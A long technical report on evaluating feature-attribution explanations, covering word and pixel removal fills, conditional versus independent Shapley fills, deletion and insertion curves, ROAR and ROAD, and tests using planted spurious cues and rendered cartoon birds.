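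Only some models are trained on text containing mask tokens. Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, to predict the words that these tokens replaced. But a sentiment classifier built from BERT may have since been trained only on complete reviews, and many newer language models have no mask token.

Replacing words produces normal text, but the result depends on the new words. "Often" reverses the review's meaning, while "hardly ever" would restore it, much as an in-painting program may redraw a dog's snout. As with image patches, one can average the scores over many replacements, in this case sampled from a language model. Rewriting the whole sentence allows more natural alternatives, but it changes several words at once, so a new label can't be traced to any one of them.

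### Training on masked text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with mask tokens, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking attention to them, and averaging over a language model's replacements. Some of these methods produce inputs that are more out of distribution than others.

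They argue mainly that such text makes explanations unreliable because training on ordinary reviews doesn't determine how a network should respond to "This ___ ___ never ___". Its output for that fragment depends partly on its random starting weights and on tendencies built into its design. Two copies of a classifier trained from different starting weights might agree on every complete review and still give the fragment scores of 30% and 70%. An explanation based on these scores would partly reflect the starting weights, while readers expect it to show what the model learned from its data.

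Their remedy is to include texts with randomly removed words in the training data, so that the model learns how to respond to them. They report that explanations from such models are closer to what readers take them to mean. As with networks retrained on blacked-out images, the explanations then describe a different model from the original. Training this way also changes what the model's score for a text with a missing word means. If the training data label "This film is ___ boring" as positive whenever the full review was positive, the model learns to predict the label from the remaining words. Its score then reflects what the missing word probably was, as well as the loss of that word.

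Hase and colleagues also tested methods of finding the most important words, including LIME and integrated gradients, on six text-classification datasets. Only their own local search consistently beat trying random sets of words.

### Keeping the same number of words

Language models that write text can also act as classifiers, by answering a prompt with "Positive" or "Negative". Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test of word attributions for these models. The test uses each word's attribution as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of the trials, and in the rest the program replaces the numbers that represent it with zeros. If the answer's probabilities stay close to the original ones, the attribution gets a high sufficiency score.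 A method can therefore do better just by giving every word a high score, because the test then keeps more of the text.

The following results are for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on film reviews. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with the network's attention to each word. Value zeroing is similar to occlusion.

| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score |
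|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target π. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.28. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.47, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 values of π, with 15 random trials each, on Llama and a model from Mistral. The five datasets covered two kinds of film review, yes-or-no questions and two writing tasks.

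With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models (0.427 and 0.365, while the other methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505 and from 0.419 to 0.467). The companion test removes the highly scored words, and a larger change in the output counts as a better result. Grad-ELLM did best on average, but on single-sentence film reviews random scores ranked first of nine methods for one model and second for the other. One possible reason is that any large change counts, including one caused by damaging the sentence. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

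The methods did better than random scores only when the target was above about one half. The models may have needed more context to do the task at all, or the methods may have ranked the top words wrongly. Huang and Chan also chose how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM used by trying several settings on the same measures, so its lead is less impressive than it looks.

In one negative review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or words near it. The phrase is a more plausible explanation, but one would have to edit the phrase and rerun the model to know whether the model had combined the three words.

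### A model that fills in a diagnosis

A mask token can also mark where a model's answer goes. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studies a version of BERT that detects dementia from speech transcripts. The program adds a sentence to the transcript that gives the patient's diagnosis, with a mask token in place of the diagnosis itself. If BERT favours "healthy" for the masked word, the prediction is healthy, while words such as "dementia" or "disordered" count towards dementia.

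They compared the mask-filling model with two ordinary BERT classifiers, one given only the transcript and the other given the same prompt as the mask-filling model. All three trained on 213 transcripts from two collections. The test set had 48 transcripts of people describing a drawing of a child stealing cookies, half of them from people with dementia. Over five training runs, the mask-filling model was right 82.9% of the time and the other two were each right 80.8% of the time, a difference of one transcript.

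A simple classifier predicted the diagnosis from the network's internal values at the mask position with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.76 at the position BERT normally uses to summarise a text. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, the score at the mask fell to 0.47.

They then used integrated gradients to find the words that seemed to support "dementia". Masking those words should lower the predicted probability of dementia, and restoring them should raise it. Positive numbers in the table are percentage-point changes in the expected direction.

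| Model | Masking top 5% | Masking top 50% | Restoring top 5% | Restoring top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-filling | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.9 | −9.2 |
| Transcript only | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 12.2 |
| Prompt, ordinary classifier | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 |

For the mask-filling model, restoring the supposed evidence for dementia made the prediction of dementia less likely. The prompt alone can't explain this, because the ordinary classifier with the same prompt behaved as expected. The highlighted words were also unconvincing as signs of dementia, since they included "something" as well as "reach" and "cookies", which come from the drawing. SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same direction for only 11 of 20 leading words.

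So a network can hold information about the diagnosis in a known place even when no short list of words explains how it got there. But the test has problems. As Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde define the two measures, restoring the masked words undoes the masking, so the results should be identical. The results differ, which suggests that the restoring test began with more of the transcript masked. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also warn that masking half of a transcript may produce out-of-distribution text. If the test uses the same mask token as the prompt, this could affect the mask-filling model most, since it has learned to fill that token with a diagnosis.

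### A loan application with two linked values

Suppose a lender's model scores applications by the number of years the applicant has worked and never uses the applicant's age:

score = 0.50 + 0.02 · (years in work − 20)

The average applicant is 45 and has worked for 20 years, which gives a score of 0.50. One applicant is 35 and has worked for 10 years, so her score is 0.30. Applicants aged 35 have worked for 12 years on average. To explain her low score by removing her years of work, one has to choose a replacement value. Filling with the mean uses 20 years for everyone. One can instead sample a value conditional on her age, by drawing from the work histories of other 35-year-olds.

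| Values kept | Score with mean fill | Score with sampling given the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Years in work | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The mean fill gives years in work a Shapley value of −0.20 and age a value of 0. Sampling a removed value conditional on the other value instead gives −0.12 for years in work and −0.08 for age. Age receives 40% of the credit, although the model doesn't use it, because age helps predict how long someone has worked. Her age also supplies most of the missing information, so removing only her years in work raises the score by 0.04 with conditional sampling, compared with 0.20 with the mean fill.

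Mean filling has the opposite weakness. It gives a 21-year-old applicant 20 years in work, which is impossible. Drawing years in work at random from all applicants can also produce impossible combinations, such as a 35-year-old with 40 years of experience. These combinations don't affect the formula above, which ignores age. But a more complicated model that uses both values would have seen no such applicants in training, so its scores for them could be almost anything. If a fifth of the draws are impossible and the model scores them at 0 rather than 1, the average falls by 0.20, as much as the effect being explained.

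The applicant may care more about what she can do next. Verma and colleagues describe methods that extend Wachter and colleagues' formula by allowing changes only to values a person can alter. These methods also add penalties for changing many values or moving far from the training data. To reach 0.50 she needs ten more years of employment, so the edited application should also raise her age to 45. The advice also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model by then.

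Restricting the changes in this way makes the advice more useful but can hide what the decision was based on. If the lender's model used age, a method that never changes age could only suggest something else, such as a smaller loan. To find out whether a model discriminates, one has to test changes to features that applicants cannot alter, such as age.

### The dispute over conditional and independent fills

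Researchers call a fill conditional if it samples the missing values given the known ones, and independent (or interventional) if it samples them without regard to the known ones. The original SHAP paper defined Shapley values with conditional fills, but its software used independent ones as an approximation because they were easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that independent fills are correct and that the definition was wrong to use conditional ones. They distinguish causes inside a model from causes in the world. The model's output depends only on the values entered, and anybody can change the age entered without changing the years in work.

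Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the other side. They say assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, and offer ways to estimate conditional fills more accurately. But a linear model doesn't behave erratically for impossible applicants, so calling its explanation wrong assumes that the conditional values are the correct ones. The two sides disagree about what to explain as well as how to calculate it. According to Sarpong and Commey, an independent fill shows how the prediction would change if one forced a value to change, while a conditional fill shows how the expected prediction changes when one learns that value.

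Crediting a feature the model does not read can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. In the loan example, the −0.08 for age is a sign that the model disadvantages younger applicants without using their age. The paper nevertheless describes serious problems with both fills, because a conditional fill needs an additional model of how the features are related and an independent fill produces out-of-distribution inputs.

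*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between fills depends on the purpose, and tests both on linear models. One model predicted whether people would die within five years, using four features, including age and waist size. When the researchers added body mass index to the features being explained, the conditional fill assigned it some of the other features' credit, although the model didn't use it. The explanation of the same model therefore depended on which unused features the researchers included.

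For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features with both fills, then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting from the top of each ranking. The ranking from the independent fill lowered the predicted risk far more. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value equals the drop in the model's output when that feature is replaced with its average.

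Conditional fills did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. An independent fill could also share the credit if the researchers trained a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

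The independent fill is the better starting point for finding what a model bases its decisions on, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends it for explaining a model. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, use this fill by default, even though it is known to exaggerate the importance of correlated features. A sensible check is to discard the impossible applicants and recalculate the values. If the ranking changes, it depended on how the model scores people who can't exist. Training on masked text, as Hase and colleagues propose, raises the same issue as a conditional fill, because the model learns to infer the missing word from the others.

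People who use the explanations are unlikely to notice which fill produced them. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight fills in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on subjects such as credit, fraud and maternal health. No fill made the reviewers' decisions reliably more accurate than showing no explanation. But the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional fills as with no explanation, and 1.49 times as high with mean fills. The study did not measure faithfulness, but its results are a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that an explanation credits the right features.

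## Scoring an explanation by deleting or inserting what it highlights

Two methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A reviewer's confidence in an explanation doesn't show that it is right, so researchers test explanations on the classifier itself. The most common tests gradually replace the highlighted features, or gradually add them to an empty image, and record the classifier's score at each step.

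### The deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the usual versions of these tests along with RISE. Deletion starts with the full image and replaces features with a fill, highest-ranked first. Insertion starts with only the fill and restores the features in the same order. Each test plots the score against the share of the image replaced or restored, and summarises the curve by the area under it. A good map should have a small deletion area, because the score drops early, and a large insertion area, because the score rises early.

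Suppose that a photograph consists of five equal segments, and a map ranks them in the order head, body, legs, sofa, wall. The made-up scores for "dog" are:

| Segments replaced or restored | Score in deletion | Score in insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Each step covers a fifth of the width of the graph, so the area under it is a fifth of the average of the scores before and after it.

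deletion area = (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.265

insertion area = (0.225 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.825 + 0.875) / 5 = 0.645

If both tests use the same fill, insertion produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting segments from the lowest-ranked to the highest. A map with the opposite ranking would therefore have a deletion area of 0.645 and an insertion area of 0.265.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that, unlike a comparison with boxes drawn by people, wouldn't penalise a map for correctly highlighting the background.

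RISE (Petsiuk et al., 2018) used different fills for the two tests. Insertion started from a blurred photograph, because a classifier might mistake an oval region restored to a plain canvas for a balloon, and because blur gave every method a higher score. Deletion used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred area contains from its surroundings.

### Judging removal by more removal

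RISE makes its maps by blacking out parts of a photograph, and the deletion test scores those maps by replacing parts of the photograph again. If black squares push a network towards "crossword puzzle" (an example of missingness bias), the map will highlight the places where black squares most reduce the network's confidence in the original label. A deletion test that also uses black squares will then give the map a good score, whether or not those places contained the evidence for that label.

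Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much it helps to make and score a map with the same fill. They made Shapley-value maps with four fills and scored every map with every fill, taking the insertion area minus the deletion area. The map made with the same fill as the test came first for three of the four test fills and second, by 0.0015, for the other. Using a different fill lowered a map's score by at most about 0.07.

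When the test used a simple in-painting program, the Shapley maps scored between 0.40 and 0.47, depending on the fill used to make them. The best gradient-type method scored 0.35. This was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Covering one segment at a time scored 0.33, and integrated gradients scored 0.23. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even the Shapley map with the least suitable fill beat the other methods.

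Their result shows that a matching fill explains only part of the lead. But the Shapley maps and the test both relied on removing segments, 25 per image, which gave the maps an advantage over methods that never remove anything. That advantage is fair if the map is meant to predict the effects of removal, but it doesn't establish whether the network used those segments to classify the intact photograph.

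The score can also fall quickly for a reason unrelated to lost evidence. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a test in which the curve for integrated gradients had by far the fastest initial fall, then stalled. The review connects this to adversarial examples, a problem it did not find with occlusion. The first few replacements may have disrupted the network's prediction while most of the evidence was still in place, and such a fall still improves the deletion-area score.

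### How the fill changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion test. They repeated the test with fills such as noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

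This happens even with a linear model, where nothing is hidden or out of distribution. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, so the output is 7. One fill sets a removed feature to zero, and another lowers its value by 1.

| Removed | Output with a fill of zero | Output when the fill lowers values by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| x₁ | 4 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

With a fill of zero, removing x₂ first gives a deletion area of 3.25, and removing x₁ first gives 3.75. A smaller area is better, so gradient times input, which scores the features 3 and 4, does better than the plain gradient, which scores them 3 and 1. When the fill instead lowers each value by 1, removing x₁ first gives 4.5 and removing x₂ first gives 5.5, so the plain gradient does better. Both maps describe the model correctly. Gradient times input gives the drop in output when a feature is set to zero,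 and the plain gradient gives the drop when it is lowered by 1, so the test result depends on the fill.

Picard and colleagues prove that for any linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are the best methods when the fill is zero. They conclude that the plain gradient is best when the fill instead adds random noise between 0 and 1. But this noise raises the feature values, so perturbing the feature with the largest weight first would raise the output fastest, while deletion rewards the fastest drop. The best order for deletion is therefore the reverse of the one they give. Their main point is still correct, because the best ranking depends on the fill.

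Insertion looked more dependable, because on the ResNet-50 the ranking of methods by insertion area changed much less with the fill. Picard and colleagues then measured how unusual the image was at each step by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, steps at which the image was out of distribution contributed 80% of the insertion area and 20% of the deletion area.

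The difference arises because insertion begins with an image made entirely of fill, while deletion begins with a normal photograph. In the five-segment example, the first two deletion steps account for 79% of the area, while most of the photograph is still intact. Picard and colleagues think that, whatever the fill, insertion favours the map that gets the image out of its strange initial state fastest. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles strange images rather than how it classified the photograph.

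### Retraining after removal

One proposed solution is to train a network on images with missing pixels before testing it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact photographs and 0.5% on the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% on the altered ones. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with altered images rather than from the loss of information.

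Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the method scores. Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They removed the 12 useless features before the informative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

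On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that compute maps for many noisy copies of the image, then average the squared maps or take their variance, did much better. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350.

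A more basic problem is that ROAR tests new networks. In the earlier example, every dog in the training photographs wears a collar. If the original network relies on the collar, a faithful map marks it, and ROAR removes it from every image. The new network then learns to recognise dogs by their muzzles, so its accuracy hardly changes and the faithful map gets a poor score. The score is poor because the photographs contain another good cue, which is a fact about the data rather than about the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

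Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original, and that redundant features can hide an effect. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give evidence against this. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs, without using a network to choose them, and then retrained.

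| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither contains any information about a model. A new network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps, which makes the removed areas more compact. The blurring program takes only the map as input, so it can't add information about the network. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also prove that a map can improve its score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, the label always equals the first of two random bits. One map marks the bit that matters to a particular model, which for some models is the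 second. Another map always marks the first bit. Removing the first bit removes the information needed to predict the label, so the uninformative map scores better.

### The shape of the holes

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the deletions themselves. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a plain patch. The new network can then learn the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

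*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which gives this example, measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that received only the pattern of removed pixels, without any colours, reached almost 80% accuracy. Accuracy with the full images was 85%.

Because the leak keeps accuracy high, it lowers a map's score when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and accuracy should fall, but raises the score when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and accuracy should stay high. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the one that averages over noisy copies of the input ranked last in one removal order and first in the other. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01.

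The paper's own test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes with the noisy neighbour averages described earlier, which makes them harder to see. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal neighbour has a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. This fill raised the correlation between the two orders to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD omits the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

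Because ROAD omits the retraining, it also tests the network that the maps are supposed to explain. But its fill works less well in large holes, so it probably still favours compact maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Separating the ranking from the fill

Blücher and colleagues kept the original network and changed the score instead. They built 40 versions of the test from five ways of filling in removed segments, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, and used each to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering. Removing the most relevant segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. They point out that anyone who wanted a particular method to win could choose a version that favors it.

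They explain this by considering what happens when segments are removed in random order. With a gentle fill, the score might fall so slowly that the area under the random curve is 0.8. A good map can then improve on random by up to 0.8 in deletion, where the ideal area is 0, but by at most 0.2 in insertion, where the ideal area is 1. With a harsh fill and a random area of 0.1, those limits become 0.1 and 0.9. They therefore subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, using the same fill for both, and call the result the symmetric relevance gain. A random ordering scores zero on average and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the fill. The map in the five-segment example scores 0.645 − 0.265 = 0.38.

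With this score, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods. But Picard and colleagues tried the score with 12 methods and 10 fills and found the rankings as unstable as before. They attribute the difference to the fact that Blücher and colleagues used no fills that remove a great deal of information.

The subtraction corrects for how strongly a fill affects the output overall, but not for a fill that affects some features more than others. In the linear example, a fill of zero gives a gain of 0.5 for ranking x₂ first and −0.5 for ranking x₁ first. Lowering each value by 1 instead gives −1 and 1, so which ranking scores higher still depends on the fill. Combining the two areas also hides whether a map is good at finding the important segments or the unimportant ones.

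### A fill made for one network

Picard and colleagues prefer to fix the fill itself. They reject in-painting because it can add new evidence as well as restore what was deleted. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an in-painting program will replace a removed husky with more snow, which adds evidence for the husky class. In another example, the program produced almost the same picture from a scattered set of holes and a compact one, so two very different saliency maps would get similar scores.

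Their own fill doesn't depend on the photograph and brings the values in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. They make it by rearranging only the pattern, while keeping the balance of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. The resulting images looked very different across networks.

The search may not find the best image. Scores for two networks are also no longer comparable, because each network has its own fill.

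### What happens when a method optimises the score

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the insertion score as a training objective. It trains a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce saliency maps for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Ra-NEM ranks the pixels in each training photograph. The method then picks a number k at random, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or blur. Training adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the classifier's probability for the original class on these altered images. Since every k is about equally likely, the average of these probabilities approximates the area under the insertion curve.

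Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The score is again the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, but here insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion sets pixels to zero.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
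| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. RISE took about 3,000 times as long as Ra-NEM to make a map. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.465 even when trained with only noise as the fill, which the test did not use, so it had evidently learned more than how to exploit one particular fill.

The choice of fills still affected the other methods. When Møller and colleagues used the same fill for both curves on ConvNeXt, RISE beat integrated gradients whether the fill was zeros, noise or blur. With blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, as in the table, integrated gradients beat RISE. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as apparently stable, but that is true only of the three tests with a single fill.

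Ra-NEM's high score shows that the training worked. It is weak evidence that the maps show what the classifier based its decision on, because the training rewarded only a high probability on partly filled images. Møller and colleagues openly assume that faithfulness as these curves define it is worth having. Someone who accepts that definition should prefer Ra-NEM on three of the four classifiers. This report defines faithfulness as matching the computation inside the network, and a map can score high without doing that.

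Their additional tests don't settle the matter. On ResNet-50, replacing the top 17% of pixels in Ra-NEM's ranking was enough on average to change the label, compared with 24% for RISE, but this is another test that removes pixels by setting them to zero. Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. But Ra-NEM uses the classifier's internal values, so randomising the weights would probably change the maps even if Ra-NEM had only learned to outline animals.

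All of these curves also rely on the assumption that one ranking can be right however many pixels are deleted or inserted. Suppose that a classifier recognises a bicycle best from the saddle when given one part, and best from the two wheels when given two. No ranking can put the saddle first and both wheels in the top two. Møller and colleagues concede that real models probably don't satisfy this assumption, but argue that anyone who presents a single map is making it too.

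### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that a study should report them together with the map. The same applies to the scores. A reader needs at least the following to interpret a deletion or insertion area:

- which classifier the test used, how its developers trained it, and whether the test retrained it
- whether the classifier score was a probability or a logit
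- the fill used to make each map, and the fill used for each curve
- the size and shape of the segments, and how many changed at each step
- the number of images and how the researchers selected them
- both areas, as well as any combination of them
- the areas for a random order with the same settings

Two networks with the same design can react very differently to the same fill if they were trained differently. Blücher and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 whose training included heavily altered images kept predicting the right class when grey segments covered much of the photograph, while a standard ResNet-50 did not.

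Random pixels are too weak a baseline when the maps being tested are smooth. Song and colleagues' results suggest also comparing each map with a random rectangle of the same area and a blurred copy of the map. If blurring improves a map's score as much as switching to a new method does, the new method may score higher only because its maps are smoother.

Researchers should also repeat the comparison with fills that have different weaknesses, such as a constant colour and in-painting, and publish the ranking for each. If the best-scoring method changes with the fill, the conclusion has to name the fill. Such a test can support the claim that replacing segments with grey in the new method's order lowered the probability of the original class faster than RISE's order did, but not the general claim that the new method's maps are more faithful.

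## Testing explanations on models whose decision basis is known

Deletion and insertion scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the right explanation is. Researchers can instead train a classifier to rely on a known feature, usually a planted spurious cue, and check whether an explanation method finds it. For example, they might paste a hospital tag onto every training X-ray of one class and see whether the network's attribution maps highlight the tag.

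### Making sure that the model uses the cue

A model won't necessarily use a cue planted in its training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained networks on photographs of faces in which a cue matched the label 98% of the time. One network was trained to recognise smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue, and another to recognise blond hair, with the person's gender as the cue. They averaged each network's accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue, so a network that used only the cue would score 50%, getting two combinations right and two wrong. The smile network scored 51.3%. The hair network scored 72.7%, so it must have used other evidence as well. A test based on the assumption that it used only gender would penalise an explanation for correctly highlighting hair.

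Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, found a larger mismatch in tabular data. All the models were trained on data with the same design, in which an added cue favoured one label in one context and the opposite label in another. Random forests learned this reversal in 82% of test cases and small neural networks in 74%. Logistic regression never learned it, and two kinds of boosted decision trees almost never did.

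The remedy is to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. They added the cue to each one and calculated

cue score = images that switch to the cue's class / images tested

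A network counted as relying on the cue only if its score was above 0.85. It counted as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

A high score shows that the cue can decide the answer, but the network may also use other features. If the tag always appears on X-rays of young children's hands, the network may recognise these X-rays from the tag or the bones. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless define the correct map as one that highlights only the tag. A map that also marks the bones loses points even if the network used them.

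### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. The cues were a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, to compare each explanation map with a map that highlighted only the tag. They did the same for normal networks given images with a tag.

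| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps looked slightly more like the tag-only map when the network ignored the tag than when it used the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could have learned almost nothing about which network produced the map. The similarity measure may exaggerate the problem, since two mostly blank maps can look alike whatever they highlight. But without normal networks for comparison, all four methods would have appeared to find the tag, and the false alarms would not have shown up.

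The blurred background was harder. All four methods struggled to reveal that a network relied on it, even on images that contained the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues were most interested in an engineer who doesn't suspect a cue and may look only at images without one. They compared maps of such images from cue-reliant and normal networks, and concluded that the maps would not alert her. But for the hand X-rays, three of the four methods did produce different maps for the two kinds of network. Their similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the study's own scale. The stronger reason for the conclusion is that the engineer has only one network, so she can't make this comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

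### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-rendered images of cartoon birds. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which makes 2,592 possible birds. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as the species, and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. To remove a beak, the program renders the same scene again without it, which leaves no hole in the image to fill.

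A bird without a beak would be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images. If the remaining parts matched three species, the training treated all three as equally correct. This taught the network that a missing part could have been any of the alternatives. The objection that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained doesn't apply to FunnyBirds, because the networks being explained were themselves trained this way.

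Hesse and colleagues don't decide in advance which parts a network should use. They measure each part's importance by removing it and recording how far the logit of the correct species falls. For an attribution map, they add up the scores inside the part's outline, which they widen slightly to include its edges. They then compare the two rankings of the five parts:

correctness = (1 + average rank correlation) / 2

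Suppose removing the beak lowers the logit by 4, the wings by 3, the tail by 2, the feet by 1 and the eyes by 0. A map that swaps the beak and the wings but ranks the other parts correctly has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a correctness of 0.95. Unrelated rankings have an average correctness of 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
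| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
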